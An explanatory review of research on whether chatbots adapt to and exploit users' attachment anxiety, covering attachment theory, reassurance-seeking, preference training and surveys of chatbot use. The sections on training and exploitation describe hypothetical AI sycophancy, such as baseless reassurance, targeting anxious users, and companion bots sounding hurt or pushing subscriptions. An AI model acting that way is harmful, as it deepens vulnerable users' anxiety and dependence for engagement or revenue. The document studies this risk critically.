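# Whether AI Systems Adapt to and Exploit Users' Attachment Insecurities

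## Attachment anxiety, reassurance-seeking and how chatbots are trained

Attachment anxiety is a lasting tendency to fear rejection or abandonment and to seek closeness and reassurance. Psychologists first studied it in infants and later in couples, and some now study how people who have it use chatbots. One concern is that a chatbot trained on users' approval, or whose maker earns money from users' time, could come to answer anxious people in whatever way keeps them asking for reassurance. This concern applies to both general-purpose chatbots, such as ChatGPT and Claude, and companion apps, such as Replika and Character.AI.

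In an invented exchange, a woman tells a chatbot that her boyfriend took six hours to answer her message and then sent only "ok". She asks whether he still cares about her. The chatbot replies that people get busy and that one short message is weak evidence about his feelings. Ten minutes later she pastes in an older, warmer message from him and asks whether he has changed. The chatbot reassures her again, at greater length. Later that night she repeats her first question in nearly the same words, although nothing new has happened. The chatbot could tell her that he surely loves her, which it has no way of knowing, or it could point out that she has asked this several times tonight and that another answer from a chatbot probably won't settle it.

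At midnight she would probably prefer to hear that he loves her. Do training and business incentives push chatbots toward that answer, and do they push harder with users like her? If so, does it hurt her?

### From infants to adults

John Bowlby, a British psychoanalyst, developed attachment theory to explain why infants react to separation from a parent by crying, clinging and searching frantically. Psychoanalysts of the time saw this behavior as a defense against emotional pain, as the psychologist Chris Fraley recounts in *Adult Attachment Theory and Research*. Bowlby noticed that the young of many other mammals behave the same way. He proposed that evolution had favored an inborn system that keeps infants near a protector, because staying close made them more likely to survive.

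The goal of the attachment system is a feeling of safety, and closeness is a means to it. A frightened person turns to an attachment figure, someone who can protect and comfort them, and keeps signaling until they feel safe again and can go back to other things. *An Overview of Attachment Theory and Research* (Mikulincer and Shaver, 2023) stresses this return because the system did not evolve for perpetual clinging.

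Bowlby's colleague Mary Ainsworth studied how infants react to separation using a laboratory procedure called the Strange Situation, in which a parent leaves a 12-month-old and then comes back. About 60% of infants get upset but calm down easily when the parent returns. Around 20% show little distress and avoid the parent. The rest, 20% or fewer, become extremely distressed and are hard to soothe, and may cling one moment and angrily resist comfort the next. Ainsworth's team also watched the families at home and found that the mothers of these anxious infants responded to them inconsistently.

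The inconsistency largely explains the behavior. If a caregiver comes only some of the time, it is reasonable for a child to cry louder and watch more closely. Mikulincer and Shaver call this strategy hyperactivation and regard it as a sensible adaptation to an unreliable partner. In adults it tends to backfire, because constant watchfulness causes conflict and deepens the doubts it was meant to settle. Avoidant people instead play down threats, keep their distance and try to cope alone.

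In 1987 Cindy Hazan and Phillip Shaver applied the theory to romantic love. They asked adults which of three short paragraphs, one for each of Ainsworth's patterns, described them best. About a fifth chose the anxious one, which describes someone who often worries that a partner doesn't really love them and who wants a closeness that "sometimes scares people away".

### How psychologists score it

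Sorting people into three categories turned out to be too crude. When researchers analyzed how answers to many separate statements correlated, they kept finding two dimensions, attachment anxiety and attachment avoidance. Avoidance is a lasting tendency to be uncomfortable with closeness and with depending on others. A person can be high on both dimensions, and people low on both count as secure. *Self-Report Measures of Adult Attachment*, a guide to the questionnaires, treats the old categories as "real" only as regions of this two-dimensional space.

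The standard questionnaires belong to a family called Experiences in Close Relationships (ECR). *The Experiences in Close Relationships-Revised (ECR-R) Questionnaire* (Fraley, Waller and Brennan, 2000) has 36 statements, 18 for anxiety and 18 for avoidance, which people rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). One anxiety item is "I often worry that my partner will not want to stay with me," and one avoidance item is "I prefer not to show a partner how I feel deep down." Some items are reverse-scored. For example, agreeing with "I do not often worry about being abandoned" indicates low anxiety, so the scorer subtracts that answer from 8. The score for each dimension is the average of its 18 items.

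Suppose the woman with the silent boyfriend fills in the questionnaire. Of the 16 forward-scored anxiety items, she gives ten a 6 and six a 5. She gives the two reverse-scored items a 2 each, which become 6s. Her total is 60 + 30 + 12 = 102, and dividing by 18 gives an anxiety score of 5.67. On avoidance, she answers 3 to the six forward-scored items and 6 to the twelve reverse-scored ones, which become 2s, for a score of 42 / 18 = 2.33. She scores high on anxiety and low on avoidance. Evraire, Dozois and Wilde (2022), in *The Contribution of Attachment Styles and Reassurance Seeking to Trust in Romantic Couples*, gave this questionnaire to 110 Canadian couples. The women averaged 2.99 on anxiety, with a standard deviation of 1.17, so her score is more than two standard deviations above their average. No particular score marks the point where anxious attachment begins, so a study that compares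 "anxious" users with others must choose a cutoff or use the scores themselves.

She might score roughly the same in a few years. Mikulincer and Shaver report a meta-analysis of 127 samples (21,072 people) in which security at one time correlated at .39 with security at a later time. A correlation of 1 would mean that everyone kept the same relative position, and 0 would mean that the earlier score didn't help predict the later one. The intervals ran from two weeks to 29 years, and many of the samples began in childhood. Adults measured over a shorter span seem steadier. In *Self-efficacy and Declines Over Time in Attachment Anxiety* (2020), Arriaga, Eller and colleagues followed couples from shortly before the birth of their first child until the child was two. Anxiety scores at the start and end correlated at .70 for one sex and .49 for the other.

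Fraley's group tracked more than 4,000 people through new relationships, job changes and other events in *Do life events lead to enduring changes in adult attachment styles?* (2020). On average, half of the events immediately shifted people's attachment, and a quarter had a lasting effect. Some people also changed lastingly after events that had no lasting effect on average. A user's attachment anxiety is therefore stable enough to persist through months of conversations with a chatbot, but changeable enough that those conversations could conceivably make it better or worse.

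### Why one answer is not enough

Reassurance-seeking means asking others to confirm that one is loved, safe or right. Everyone does it, but psychologists call it excessive when a person keeps asking after getting an answer. The idea goes back to James Coyne's work on depression in the 1970s. In Coyne's account, a mildly depressed person feels guilty and worthless and asks people close to them whether the relationship is secure. Those people offer reassurance at first, but the person doubts that they mean it and asks again. Eventually the others grow frustrated and pull away, which seems to confirm the original fear.

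Thomas Joiner and colleagues made this account measurable. They defined excessive reassurance-seeking as a fairly stable tendency to keep pressing others to confirm that one is lovable and worthy, even after they have done so. *Why do people seek reassurance and check repeatedly?* applies the same definition to obsessive-compulsive disorder. In the six studies in Joiner and Metalsky's *Excessive Reassurance Seeking*, the behavior formed a coherent trait, distinct from related ones, and was tied to depression more specifically than other interpersonal habits were. *Excessive reassurance seeking, depression, and interpersonal rejection* (Starr and Davila, 2008) pooled 38 studies with nearly 7,000 participants and found a correlation of .32 with depression. The correlation with rejection by others was only .14 across 16 studies, so the evidence that excessive reassurance-seeking drives others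 away is weaker than Coyne's account would suggest.

Depression may not be the main driver. Evraire and colleagues had couples keep an online diary for 14 days. After controlling for depressive symptoms, they found that people higher in attachment anxiety sought more reassurance from day to day, and people higher in avoidance sought less. The effect was small. Each extra point on the seven-point anxiety scale was associated with about a tenth of a point more daily reassurance-seeking, also on a seven-point scale. Most people in the study sought hardly any reassurance on a given day.

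Anxious people keep asking for reassurance partly because it relieves their dread. *A theoretical review of interpersonal emotion regulation in eating disorders* describes this as negative reinforcement, meaning that a behavior becomes more likely because it ends something unpleasant. Each time asking reduces the dread, the person becomes a little more likely to ask again. This would be harmless if the relief lasted, but it fades because they doubt the answer and wonder whether their partner meant it or was just being nice. Evraire and colleagues note that anxiously attached people often do not believe the reassurance they receive. In their diaries, anxious women who sought more reassurance on one day trusted their partners slightly less on the next, while anxious men showed no such drop.

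Reassurance from a partner seems less helpful over longer periods. Arriaga and colleagues surveyed 137 couples five times over about two years and asked each partner how available and sensitive the other had been when needed. People who felt more reassured were less anxious at the time, but they did not become less anxious over time. Anxiety did fall in parents who drew a sense of competence from looking after their baby. The researchers argue that reassurance brings temporary relief but does not change the low opinion of oneself underlying the anxiety, and that relying heavily on a partner may keep that opinion in place. The data are consistent with this explanation but do not prove it, because the researchers did not assign couples to give more or less reassurance. Reassurance did not make anyone worse in this study either. An earlier study they describe suggests that some kinds of support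 do help, since people whose partners validated their personal goals became less anxious over time.

A human partner eventually interrupts the loop by getting tired, going to bed or snapping. Psychologists have included this reaction in their measurements, and half of the daily score in the Canadian diaries came from asking whether the partner had become irritated or fed up. A chatbot is available at midnight and shows no irritation at being asked the same thing again. In *Attachment Styles and AI Chatbot Interactions Among College Students*, Lin and Hou (2026) interviewed seven undergraduates about ChatGPT, and one called it "instantly responsive to me and never makes me feel disappointed". None of the seven described themselves as anxiously attached, so the interviews cannot show how an anxious person responds to such a partner. Under attachment theory, reliable answers might supply the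 consistency that an anxious person lacked early on and calm the attachment system, or they might reward every bout of asking and leave the person no reason to stop.

### What training rewards

Which guess comes true depends partly on the chatbot's replies, which depend on its training. A chatbot runs on a language model, a program that first learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of writing. Developers then adjust the model, in large part through preference training, which trains it to produce the answers that people, or a model of their preferences, rate more highly.

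In the classic version, raters see two answers to the same message and pick the better one. Developers use the picks to fit a second model, called a reward model, which gives every answer a score $r$. They choose the scores so that the chance of a rater preferring answer A to answer B comes out as

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

The formula gives 50% when the two scores are equal and about 73% when A scores one point higher. The developers then adjust the chatbot until its answers tend to score well. The raters may be paid contractors, ordinary users pressing a thumbs-up button, or sometimes another AI model.

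A hundred raters might be shown two replies to the midnight message. Answer A tells the woman that her boyfriend surely loves her. Answer B points out that she has asked this several times and suggests that she talk to him tomorrow. If 73 raters pick A, it scores a full point higher than B, and training moves the chatbot toward answers like A. The raters judge a single reply on the spot, and nobody checks months later whether the woman is less afraid. Their ratings can reflect the immediate relief that Arriaga and colleagues found, but not what happens over two years. Developers can correct for this, for instance by telling raters to mark down baseless comfort or by collecting judgments weeks later. How far they do so is a separate question, but without such corrections, training favors answers like A.

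Answer A is an example of sycophancy, which means agreeing with, flattering or validating users at the expense of accuracy or the users' own interests. A reply can be warm without being sycophantic. The chatbot's opening reply, that a short message is weak evidence about someone's feelings, was both reassuring and true. "He surely loves you" is sycophantic because the chatbot has no evidence for it.

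The rater feedback described so far pushes a chatbot toward the same answer for everyone. To treat anxious users differently, the chatbot needs signs of their anxiety in the text it reads. The conversation itself may contain them, as when a user asks about the same thing three times in an hour. Stored memory can add more. Many chatbots can save facts from earlier conversations and add them to the model's input, out of the user's sight, before it answers. A note such as "worries that her boyfriend will leave" would then influence a reply to a question about weekend plans. Changing answers according to what the system knows or infers about the user is called personalization, and it can be done by giving the model more text to read, without changing the model itself.

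Preference training shapes how a model's answers depend on the text that comes before them. If people who write anxiously reward unfounded comfort more than other people do, training on their ratings can teach a model to offer more of it wherever the writing looks anxious. This would not require a programmed rule about attachment or a concept of attachment anxiety in the model. A learned association between certain phrases and a thumbs-up would be enough.

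A company can also produce the same behavior on purpose. It might instruct a companion character to sound hurt when the user wants to leave, or to ask lonely users to subscribe. In that case someone made a decision, and there may be a record of it. When the behavior comes from training, there may be no such decision, and the developers may not know about the behavior until someone tests for it. An intermediate case is a company that notices that clingy replies lengthen conversations and does nothing to change them. These cases differ in who is to blame and where an investigator should look. The woman at midnight may not be able to tell them apart, so exploitation here means gaining reward, use or revenue from a user's vulnerability to that user's detriment, whether or not anyone intended it.

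### What a finding of exploitation needs

To show that a chatbot adapts to attachment anxiety and exploits it, researchers would have to establish four things:

1. The system can detect the trait, from what the user types or from what it has stored.
2. It answers users with the trait differently from other users.
3. The difference earns something, such as higher ratings in training, longer use or more revenue.
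4. The user ends up worse off than she would have been with different answers.

Any of these can be true without the others. A skilled therapist notices when a client is anxious and responds accordingly. A chatbot might do the same by being gentler with an anxious user while declining to keep repeating the same reassurance. The ability to detect attachment anxiety is therefore not evidence of harm, and neither is higher revenue, because people also pay for things that help them.

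Harm is probably the hardest to establish. Anxious people tend to have more trouble in their relationships whether or not they use a chatbot, so unhappiness among anxious heavy users is weak evidence that the chatbot contributed to it. A study needs to compare similar people who got different answers from a chatbot, and to follow them long enough to see later effects, because reassurance looks helpful at first.

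A chatbot could also harm anxious users in a simpler way, without detecting their anxiety, by giving everyone the same excessive reassurance. A secure user might ignore it, while an anxious one might come back for more. Research on couples makes this difference plausible. Evraire and colleagues cite a diary study in which women high in attachment anxiety reported a worse mood the day after seeking reassurance from their partners, while women low in it reported a better one. A company could therefore earn money from anxious users without its product treating them differently. Targeting is narrower, because it means behaving harmfully only toward users who show signs of a particular vulnerability.

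Testing whether a chatbot gives too much reassurance in general is different from testing whether it gives more to anxious users. Imagine a chatbot that gives unfounded reassurance in 15% of its answers to everyone, and another that gives it in 10% of its answers to most people but in 60% of its answers to the one user in ten who sounds anxious. The second chatbot's average is also 15% (0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 60%), so an auditor who measured only the overall rate could not tell them apart. To see the difference, the auditor would have to send both chatbots the same question twice, with signs of anxiety in only one version, and compare the replies.

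## ChatGPT logs of 168 young adults: whether attachment style shows in what people type

An auditor who plants signs of anxiety in a test message has to know what those signs look like, and a chatbot can respond to them only if anxious people write differently. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Attachment Styles Shape ChatGPT Usage?*, looked for such differences in real chat histories. Between November 2024 and July 2025, they recruited 510 young adults who said they had used ChatGPT at least ten times in the past two weeks. They recruited them through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Of these, 168 people aged 18 to 25 completed questionnaires on both attachment and their experiences with ChatGPT. After excluding short chat histories and those mostly in other languages, the researchers analyzed 19,930 messages from the remaining 105 histories.

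The researchers measured attachment with a short form of the ECR, which has six statements each for anxiety and avoidance instead of 18. One anxiety statement is "I need a lot of reassurance that I am loved by my partner." Short scales are noisier than long ones, and random noise tends to make real links look weaker than they are. Cronbach's alpha, which measures how consistently people answer the statements in a scale, was .70 for anxiety and .69 for avoidance, around the usual minimum for research.

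### What anxious users reported

The researchers first tested whether attachment scores predicted people's answers about ChatGPT, after adjusting for age, gender and how often they used it. In the table, β is how many standard deviations an answer rises when an attachment score rises by one standard deviation and everything else stays the same. Stars mark links that remained statistically significant after correcting for multiple tests.

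| Answers about ChatGPT | β for anxiety | β for avoidance |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional engagement | 0.43* | 0.01 |
| Trust in its information | 0.27* | −0.15* |
| Feeling more capable | 0.13* | −0.17* |
| Changes in own behavior | 0.19* | 0.03 |
| Worry about relying on it | 0.18 | 0.02 |

Emotional engagement with ChatGPT has the strongest link to attachment style. It covers feeling understood by ChatGPT, feeling relief after discussing personal matters with it, and finding it easier to share struggles with ChatGPT than with people. About 39% of participants agreed with that last statement, and anxiously attached participants agreed more. Adding the two attachment scores to the analysis explained another 13.5% of the variation in emotional engagement, compared with 10.8% for trust and 4.6% for behavior change.

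The "behavior change" questions covered only writing style, learning and professional communication, so the result does not show that anxious people follow ChatGPT's relationship advice. The study measured trust with a single statement about accurate information.

The paper's introduction lists "increased dependence" among the findings for anxious users, but the results do not support it. The only relevant question measured worry about relying too heavily on ChatGPT for tasks, and the link between this worry and anxiety was not statistically significant. The estimate was nearly as large as the one for behavior change but less precise, so a link remains possible. The question could also miss actual dependence, because someone who needs a chatbot to calm down every night may not worry about it.

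Anxious participants did not send noticeably more messages either. The correlation between attachment anxiety and message count was .05. This is a weak test of whether anxiety makes people use ChatGPT more, because the study recruited only frequent users and their histories ranged from three months to three years.

Some of the survey results may reflect a general tendency to agree with survey statements. Agreeing raises a person's score on five of the six anxiety items but only three of the six avoidance items, and the ChatGPT questions also asked how far people agreed. Someone with this tendency would therefore look both anxious and enthusiastic about ChatGPT, but only average on avoidance. The tendency could inflate the links with anxiety, but it cannot explain why avoidant people trusted ChatGPT less.

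The survey also cannot show what causes what. Anxious people may turn to ChatGPT for comfort, or a third factor such as loneliness may make people both more anxious about their relationships and more attached to ChatGPT.

### What anxious users typed

Word counts avoid the problem of people who agree with everything. The researchers used a program called LIWC to calculate what share of a text consists of categories such as emotion words, pronouns and words about the future. They analyzed only messages of fewer than 20 words, to exclude pasted essays and code. They then averaged the results for each person, so that each of the 105 people counted equally, however many messages they had sent. The length limit also excluded long messages about people's worries, so the analysis may have missed some of the clearest signs of anxiety.

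The researchers compared attachment anxiety with 46 measures of language. With so many tests, two or three would probably look significant even if attachment anxiety had nothing to do with language. To guard against this, they used the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which adjusts each test's p-value, the probability of finding a correlation at least that strong if no real link exists. The procedure ranks the p-values from smallest to largest, multiplies each by the number of tests and divides it by its rank. The seventh-smallest was .006, which becomes .006 × 46 / 7, or about .04, below the usual threshold of .05. The eighth was .015, which becomes about .09, above the threshold.

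Seven measures passed. Anxious people used more emotion words overall (r = .31), including more positive and more negative ones. They also used "I", "me" and "my" more often (r = .28), and used more words about the future, social life and belonging to a group. The pattern held when the researchers controlled for how many messages each person had sent. With only 105 people, the estimates are imprecise, and the true correlation for emotion words could plausibly be anywhere from about .13 to .47.

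None of the 46 measures was reliably linked to attachment avoidance. That would make sense if avoidant people keep their feelings out of their messages, but a study this small could also have missed weak links.

Two of the researchers then read 200 messages, half from ten highly anxious users and half from ten highly avoidant ones. Most were requests for homework or technical help, which made up 59% of the anxious users' messages and 77% of the avoidant users'. Requests for information made up another 15% and 11%. The anxious users expressed feelings or treated ChatGPT as a companion in 13% of their messages, compared with 7% for the avoidant users. One anxious user wrote "i miss my ex and i can't sleep because of it", and another asked, "Can you please love me?" With only ten people in each group, one or two of them could account for the difference. There was no group of secure users for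 comparison.

Wang and colleagues conclude that people may reveal their attachment style even while using ChatGPT for ordinary tasks, which goes a little further than the evidence. The word counts mixed homework questions with messages about breakups. If anxious people sent more messages about breakups, those alone could have raised their averages, even if their homework questions looked like everyone else's. The researchers could check this by repeating the analysis on homework messages only, but they do not report doing so.

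### How much one cue reveals

A correlation of .31 between emotion words and attachment anxiety says little about any one person. Suppose that 20% of users count as highly anxious, which is roughly the share Wang and colleagues give for adults in general. Suppose also that both anxiety and the use of emotion words follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. The most anxious 20% then begin 0.84 standard deviations above the average. A user whose use of emotion words is one standard deviation above average has an expected anxiety score 0.31 standard deviations above average, and the scores of people like her vary around that point with a standard deviation of 0.95. Her chance of being in the highly anxious group is

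$$P = 1 - \Phi\left(\frac{0.84 - 0.31}{\sqrt{1 - 0.31^2}}\right) \approx 0.29$$

where Φ gives the share of a normal distribution that lies below a value. The cue has raised her chance from 20% to 29%. A user two standard deviations above average would have a 41% chance, but only about 2% of people write that emotionally. Correcting for the noise in the anxiety questionnaire would raise the correlation to about .37 and the 29% to 31%.

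A chatbot that treated every user like her as highly anxious would be wrong 71% of the time, but it would still reach anxious people about one and a half times as often as if it picked users at random. Targeting only requires a cue that shifts a system's behavior toward a group, so a cue can be nearly useless for diagnosing individuals and still be enough for targeting.

Word counts may do even worse with new people. In *A randomised cross over trial examining the linguistic markers of depression*, researchers combined many such measures to predict the symptoms of people whose data they had held back. The measures explained only 3% of the variation in anxiety symptoms and 8% in depressive symptoms, while the correlation of .31 in the ChatGPT logs corresponds to about 10%. Anxiety symptoms are not the same as attachment anxiety, but the comparison suggests that the link in the logs could shrink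 in another sample.

### Language models and longer text

A language model can use more information than word counts. "I love this song" and "do you think he still loves me" each contain an emotion word, but only the second is a request for reassurance. A model can also use everything a person has written in a conversation.

Bredgaard, Trinhammer and Bassignana (2025), in *The Language of Attachment*, tested whether models could identify patients' attachment style from transcripts of 78 therapy sessions. Trained experts had already classified each patient as secure, avoidant or preoccupied (close to attachment anxiety). The researchers trained small language models on 66 sessions and tested them on the other 12. On passages of at least 150 words, the models were right about 60% of the time on average, and 67% when five of them voted. In earlier rounds of testing, accuracy was usually higher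 on longer passages. One model's accuracy rose from 49% on single remarks to 59% on passages of at least 250 words.

These numbers make the models look more accurate than they are. The models labeled too many patients preoccupied, the most common category in their training data. The vote correctly identified an average of only 48% of the passages in each of the three categories, compared with 33% for random guessing. Twelve patients is also a very small sample, and people in therapy talk about their feelings far more than people asking for homework help do. Llama 3.1 70B, a general-purpose model with no special training for the task, was right 29% of the time.

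*An AI-Supported Methodology for Identifying Attachment Styles* (2025) reports success with a prompted model, but on an easier test. The researchers had the model label accounts by people who had been through an acute psychological crisis, then checked whether "fearful" was the most common label, as theory predicted. A model could pass by labeling almost everyone fearful, so the result is weak evidence that it can tell one person's style from another's.

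Research on personality in general, most of it on the standard set of broad traits called the Big Five, offers more evidence. Of these traits, neuroticism, a tendency toward worry and distress, most resembles attachment anxiety. Cögendez, Zimmermann and Zufferey (2026), in *Can LLMs Infer Conversational Agent Users' Personality Traits from Chat History?*, collected 62,090 ChatGPT conversations from 668 people. They trained models to sort people into three levels of each trait, and in several cases the models beat random guessing. Accuracy reached 61%, and the models did particularly well on emotional stability, the opposite of neuroticism, as Desmarais reported in *AI can predict your personality from chat history, study finds* (2026). Longer histories gave better results. For extraversion, conversations about relationships and personal reflection improved accuracy by 44% relative to the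 baseline, so the topics an anxious person might bring to a chatbot can also be the most revealing.

Researchers disagree about how well a model can infer personality without special training. Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Personality Inference From Semistructured Interviews Using Large Language Models*, gave GPT-5 mini interviews with 518 people, averaging nearly 3,000 words each. Its estimates of neuroticism correlated at −.03 with people's own questionnaire scores, no better than guessing. *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?* (2025) had earlier tested three other models on the same set of interviews, and the best correlation for any trait was .27. But in Wright, Ringwald and colleagues' *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text* (2026), commercial models without special training agreed with people's self-ratings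 about as well as friends or relatives typically do, or better. Those participants had kept video diaries or recorded whatever came into their heads. Zhu and colleagues suggest that such unconstrained talk may reveal more than answers to set interview questions.

When Zhu and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 mini on interviews paired with questionnaire scores, the correlation for neuroticism rose substantially, to between .40 and .42. They tested this on a single held-out fifth of their sample, so the exact figure is uncertain. If a model could estimate attachment anxiety equally well, a user it scored two standard deviations above average would have about a 50% chance of being in the most anxious fifth. A company would need questionnaire scores from hundreds of users to train a model this way, whereas preference training doesn't require any.

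A chatbot can also ask users about themselves. In *Large Language Models Can Infer Personality from Free-Form User Interactions* (2024), a chatbot built on GPT-4 talked with people and then estimated their Big Five traits. Its estimates correlated with their questionnaire scores at .44 on average when the researchers had told it to draw out personal information, and at .22 when the conversation was more natural. A companion app that asks about a user's day and relationships may routinely collect such information.

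### Disclosing more than one means to

People who ask ChatGPT for help with an essay probably do not think they are disclosing their fear of abandonment. Wang and colleagues argue that this makes the usual privacy advice inadequate. A habit of writing about oneself and one's feelings is harder to remove from a message than a name or address.

For *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) collected the ChatGPT histories of 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan and removed messages in which they described themselves. A language model could still infer most users' country and gender from the rest. It also made systematic mistakes, partly because it associated technical subjects with men, and it misclassified half of the women as men. A model that guessed at attachment style, a more complex trait, could make similar errors, for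 example by treating anyone who writes emotionally as anxious.

Conversations about mental health can reveal much more. In the most extreme case reported in *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026), a model correctly inferred 15 of 21 personal attributes, including clinical ones, from one conversation.

Stored memory can preserve a chatbot's guess about a user. Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, examined what ChatGPT had saved about users in the same four countries. ChatGPT had created over 95% of the entries without an explicit request from the user, and it sometimes recorded passing symptoms as permanent traits. It might therefore save a lasting note describing someone as insecure in relationships after she spent one bad week worrying about a breakup.

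Wang and colleagues describe how a company might profit from such information, for example by putting up a paywall when a user seems to need reassurance. They did not observe a chatbot doing this, but say a future one could. They propose design changes and legal limits on psychological profiling. The histories they collected included ChatGPT's replies, about half of them from GPT-4o, which newer models have since replaced. But the researchers analyzed only what users typed, so their study cannot show whether ChatGPT answered anxious people differently.

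## Surveys linking attachment anxiety to problematic chatbot use

Wang and colleagues asked only one question about dependence, which was whether people worried about relying on ChatGPT. In *Attachment Anxiety and Problematic Use of Conversational Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Heng and Zhang asked about problematic use itself, meaning use that a person cannot control and that harms other parts of life. In March and April 2024 they recruited 572 people through Wenjuanxing, a Chinese survey website. They kept the 504 who had used conversational AI and answered carefully. The average age was 22.5.

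Participants filled in four questionnaires. The first was a six-item version of the ECR's anxiety scale, and the second measured how strong an emotional bond they felt with the AI. The third measured how humanlike they thought AI was, with statements such as "I think AI is alive." The fourth measured problematic use with six statements, such as "I tried to reduce my use of CAI [conversational AI] but was unsuccessful."

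Most people reported little problematic use, with an average of 2.12 on a scale from 1 to 5. Those higher in attachment anxiety reported more problematic use (r = .48), felt a stronger bond with the AI (r = .50), and were more inclined to see it as humanlike (r = .48).

### The path through an emotional bond

Heng and Zhang proposed that people with high attachment anxiety become emotionally attached to the AI, and that this attachment makes their use hard to control. They tested this with regressions that adjusted for age, sex, education and the tendency to see AI as humanlike. The paper labels its coefficients β, which usually means they are standardized, but they are consistent with its reported correlations only if they are unstandardized, in raw scale points.

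Each additional point of attachment anxiety was associated with a score 0.445 points higher on the seven-point bond scale. Among people with equal anxiety, each additional point on the bond scale was associated with 0.384 points more problematic use. Multiplying these coefficients gives 0.171, the indirect association between anxiety and problematic use through the bond. The direct association is 0.089, for a total of 0.260. The bond therefore accounts for about two-thirds of the association, at least for people with an average tendency to see AI as humanlike. The paper reports an indirect effect of 0.434, or 38.7% of the total, but those figures do not follow from its coefficients.

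Both parts of the link were stronger in people who saw AI as more humanlike. If $h$ is how many points someone scores above the average on that scale, the coefficients imply that one extra point of attachment anxiety goes with this much more problematic use:

$$(0.445 + 0.200h) \times 0.384 + (0.089 + 0.081h)$$

The table works this out for people one standard deviation below the average, at the average, and one standard deviation above it.

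| Tendency to see AI as humanlike | Through the bond | Not through the bond | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| Average | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.26 |
| High | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.42 |

*People with attachment anxiety are more vulnerable to problematic AI use*, a news summary of the study (Petrova, 2025), reports that anxiety was not significantly related to problematic use in people who scored low on this tendency. That is true only of the part of the association that does not run through the bond. The total association for these people is still about 0.10, though the original paper does not test whether it differs from zero.

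These numbers come from answers people gave on one occasion, so they cannot show that the bond came before the problematic use. The published correlations can also support the opposite order, in which anxious people first lose control of their use and only later grow fond of the chatbot. Without the humanlike scale in the model, the bond accounts for 79% of the link between anxiety and problematic use. If the order is reversed, problematic use accounts for 68% of the link between anxiety and the bond, which would also look like a good result. Yan (2026), in *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings*, therefore treats mediation models built on one-time surveys as associations with no demonstrated order in time.

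The bond and problematic use also correlated at .80, which is so high that the two questionnaires may partly measure the same thing.

Dagnino, Fante and colleagues (2026), in *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, reviewed 37 studies of problematic AI use and listed anxious attachment among the traits associated with emotional dependence on AI. However, most of the studies were one-time surveys, and more than half sampled college or university students.

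### Anxiety toward an AI

While Heng and Zhang measured anxiety about other people, Yang and Oshio (2025) built a questionnaire about people's relationships with AI, the Experiences in Human-AI Relationships Scale, in *Using attachment theory to conceptualize and measure the experiences in human-AI relationships*. They ran two pilot studies and a main study, which had 265 participants according to Cosmos' *Is your chatbot your friend?* The scale has seven statements, which people rate from 1 to 7. *Beyond Overlap*, a later study that used the scale, quotes one of them, "I often ask AI to show more feeling and affection."

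Yang and Oshio distinguish two dimensions that resemble those of the ECR. People high in attachment anxiety toward AI want emotional reassurance from it and fear that its responses will be inadequate. People high in avoidance are uncomfortable with closeness to an AI and prefer emotional distance. About 39% of participants saw AI as a constant, dependable presence, according to Waseda University's *Attachment Theory* (2025). The university also cautions that the findings do not mean people are forming genuine emotional attachments to AI.

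Someone can be anxious about people without being anxious about AI. The woman whose boyfriend sent only "ok" scores high on the ECR because she fears he will leave her. If she uses a chatbot only for homework, she would probably disagree that she asks it for affection. Even if she asks it about him every night, she is afraid of losing her boyfriend, not the chatbot. A man who feels secure with his wife and friends might still worry about whether his companion app likes him.

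The difference matters for research on exploitation because attachment anxiety toward people usually exists before someone uses a chatbot, so it can indicate who was already vulnerable. Anxiety toward an AI may be a result of using it. A companion character that was affectionate one day and cold the next might produce such anxiety in a person who had none, much as inconsistent care seems to do in infants. Researchers who used the newer scale to identify vulnerable users could then mistake harm caused by the chatbot for a vulnerability that existed beforehand. A link between wanting affection from an AI and being emotionally dependent on one would also be unsurprising, since the two questionnaires would measure nearly the same thing.

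### A survey with weaker links

Greenwood and Shang (2026), in *Youth and emotional vulnerability predict chatbot appeal*, surveyed 361 American chatbot users in December 2025, half aged 18 to 24 and half aged 48 to 54. They measured attachment anxiety with six statements about close relationships in general, such as "I often worry that other people do not really love me."

Attachment anxiety had no relation to how often people used chatbots. Among the younger participants, each extra point of anxiety on a five-point scale was associated with a 0.01-point decrease in frequency, also on a five-point scale (95% CI: −0.15 to 0.13). Similarly, in the ChatGPT logs, anxious people sent hardly any more messages than others.

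Attachment anxiety was not reliably related to comfort either. The survey measured comfort with statements such as "chatbots are a great source of emotional support for me." Anxiety was related to finding chatbots easier to deal with than people, with a correlation of .15 after adjusting for age group. Among younger participants, perceived ease was 0.33 points higher on a seven-point scale for each additional point of anxiety. Anxiety and age together explained only 3% of the differences in perceived ease.

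These results do not contradict Heng and Zhang's main finding, because Greenwood and Shang did not measure loss of control, and frequent use is not the same as problematic use. People can use a chatbot all day without any trouble stopping, as a programmer might, or be unable to stop even if they open one only at midnight.

The two surveys' findings about feelings seem to conflict. In the Chinese survey, attachment anxiety correlated at .50 with an emotional bond to the AI. In the American survey, the best estimate of its association with feeling comforted among young adults corresponds to a correlation of roughly .10, and the top of the confidence interval to only about .25. Feeling comforted differs from feeling a bond, but one would expect the two to go together.

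The gap may be partly due to the chatbots each survey covered. The American questionnaire named ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini as examples, while Heng and Zhang asked about conversational AI of any kind, which could include products designed for companionship. The Chinese respondents may also have tended to answer all the questions in a similar way, since all four questionnaires correlated with one another at .48 or more. Wang and colleagues, who also used an online sample, found a fairly strong link between anxiety and emotional engagement with ChatGPT. But their measure combined relief with finding it easier to share struggles with ChatGPT than with people, and only ease was related to anxiety in the American survey.

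Greenwood and Shang suggest that the appeal of an easy conversation may differ from its emotional benefit, so anxious people may be drawn to chatbots whether or not they come away comforted. This would fit the research on reassurance, in which anxious people keep asking for answers that they do not quite believe. Ease also appeals to people who are not anxious, however. In Lin and Hou's interviews, students with different attachment styles all valued ChatGPT as a place to talk without being judged.

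### Which comes first

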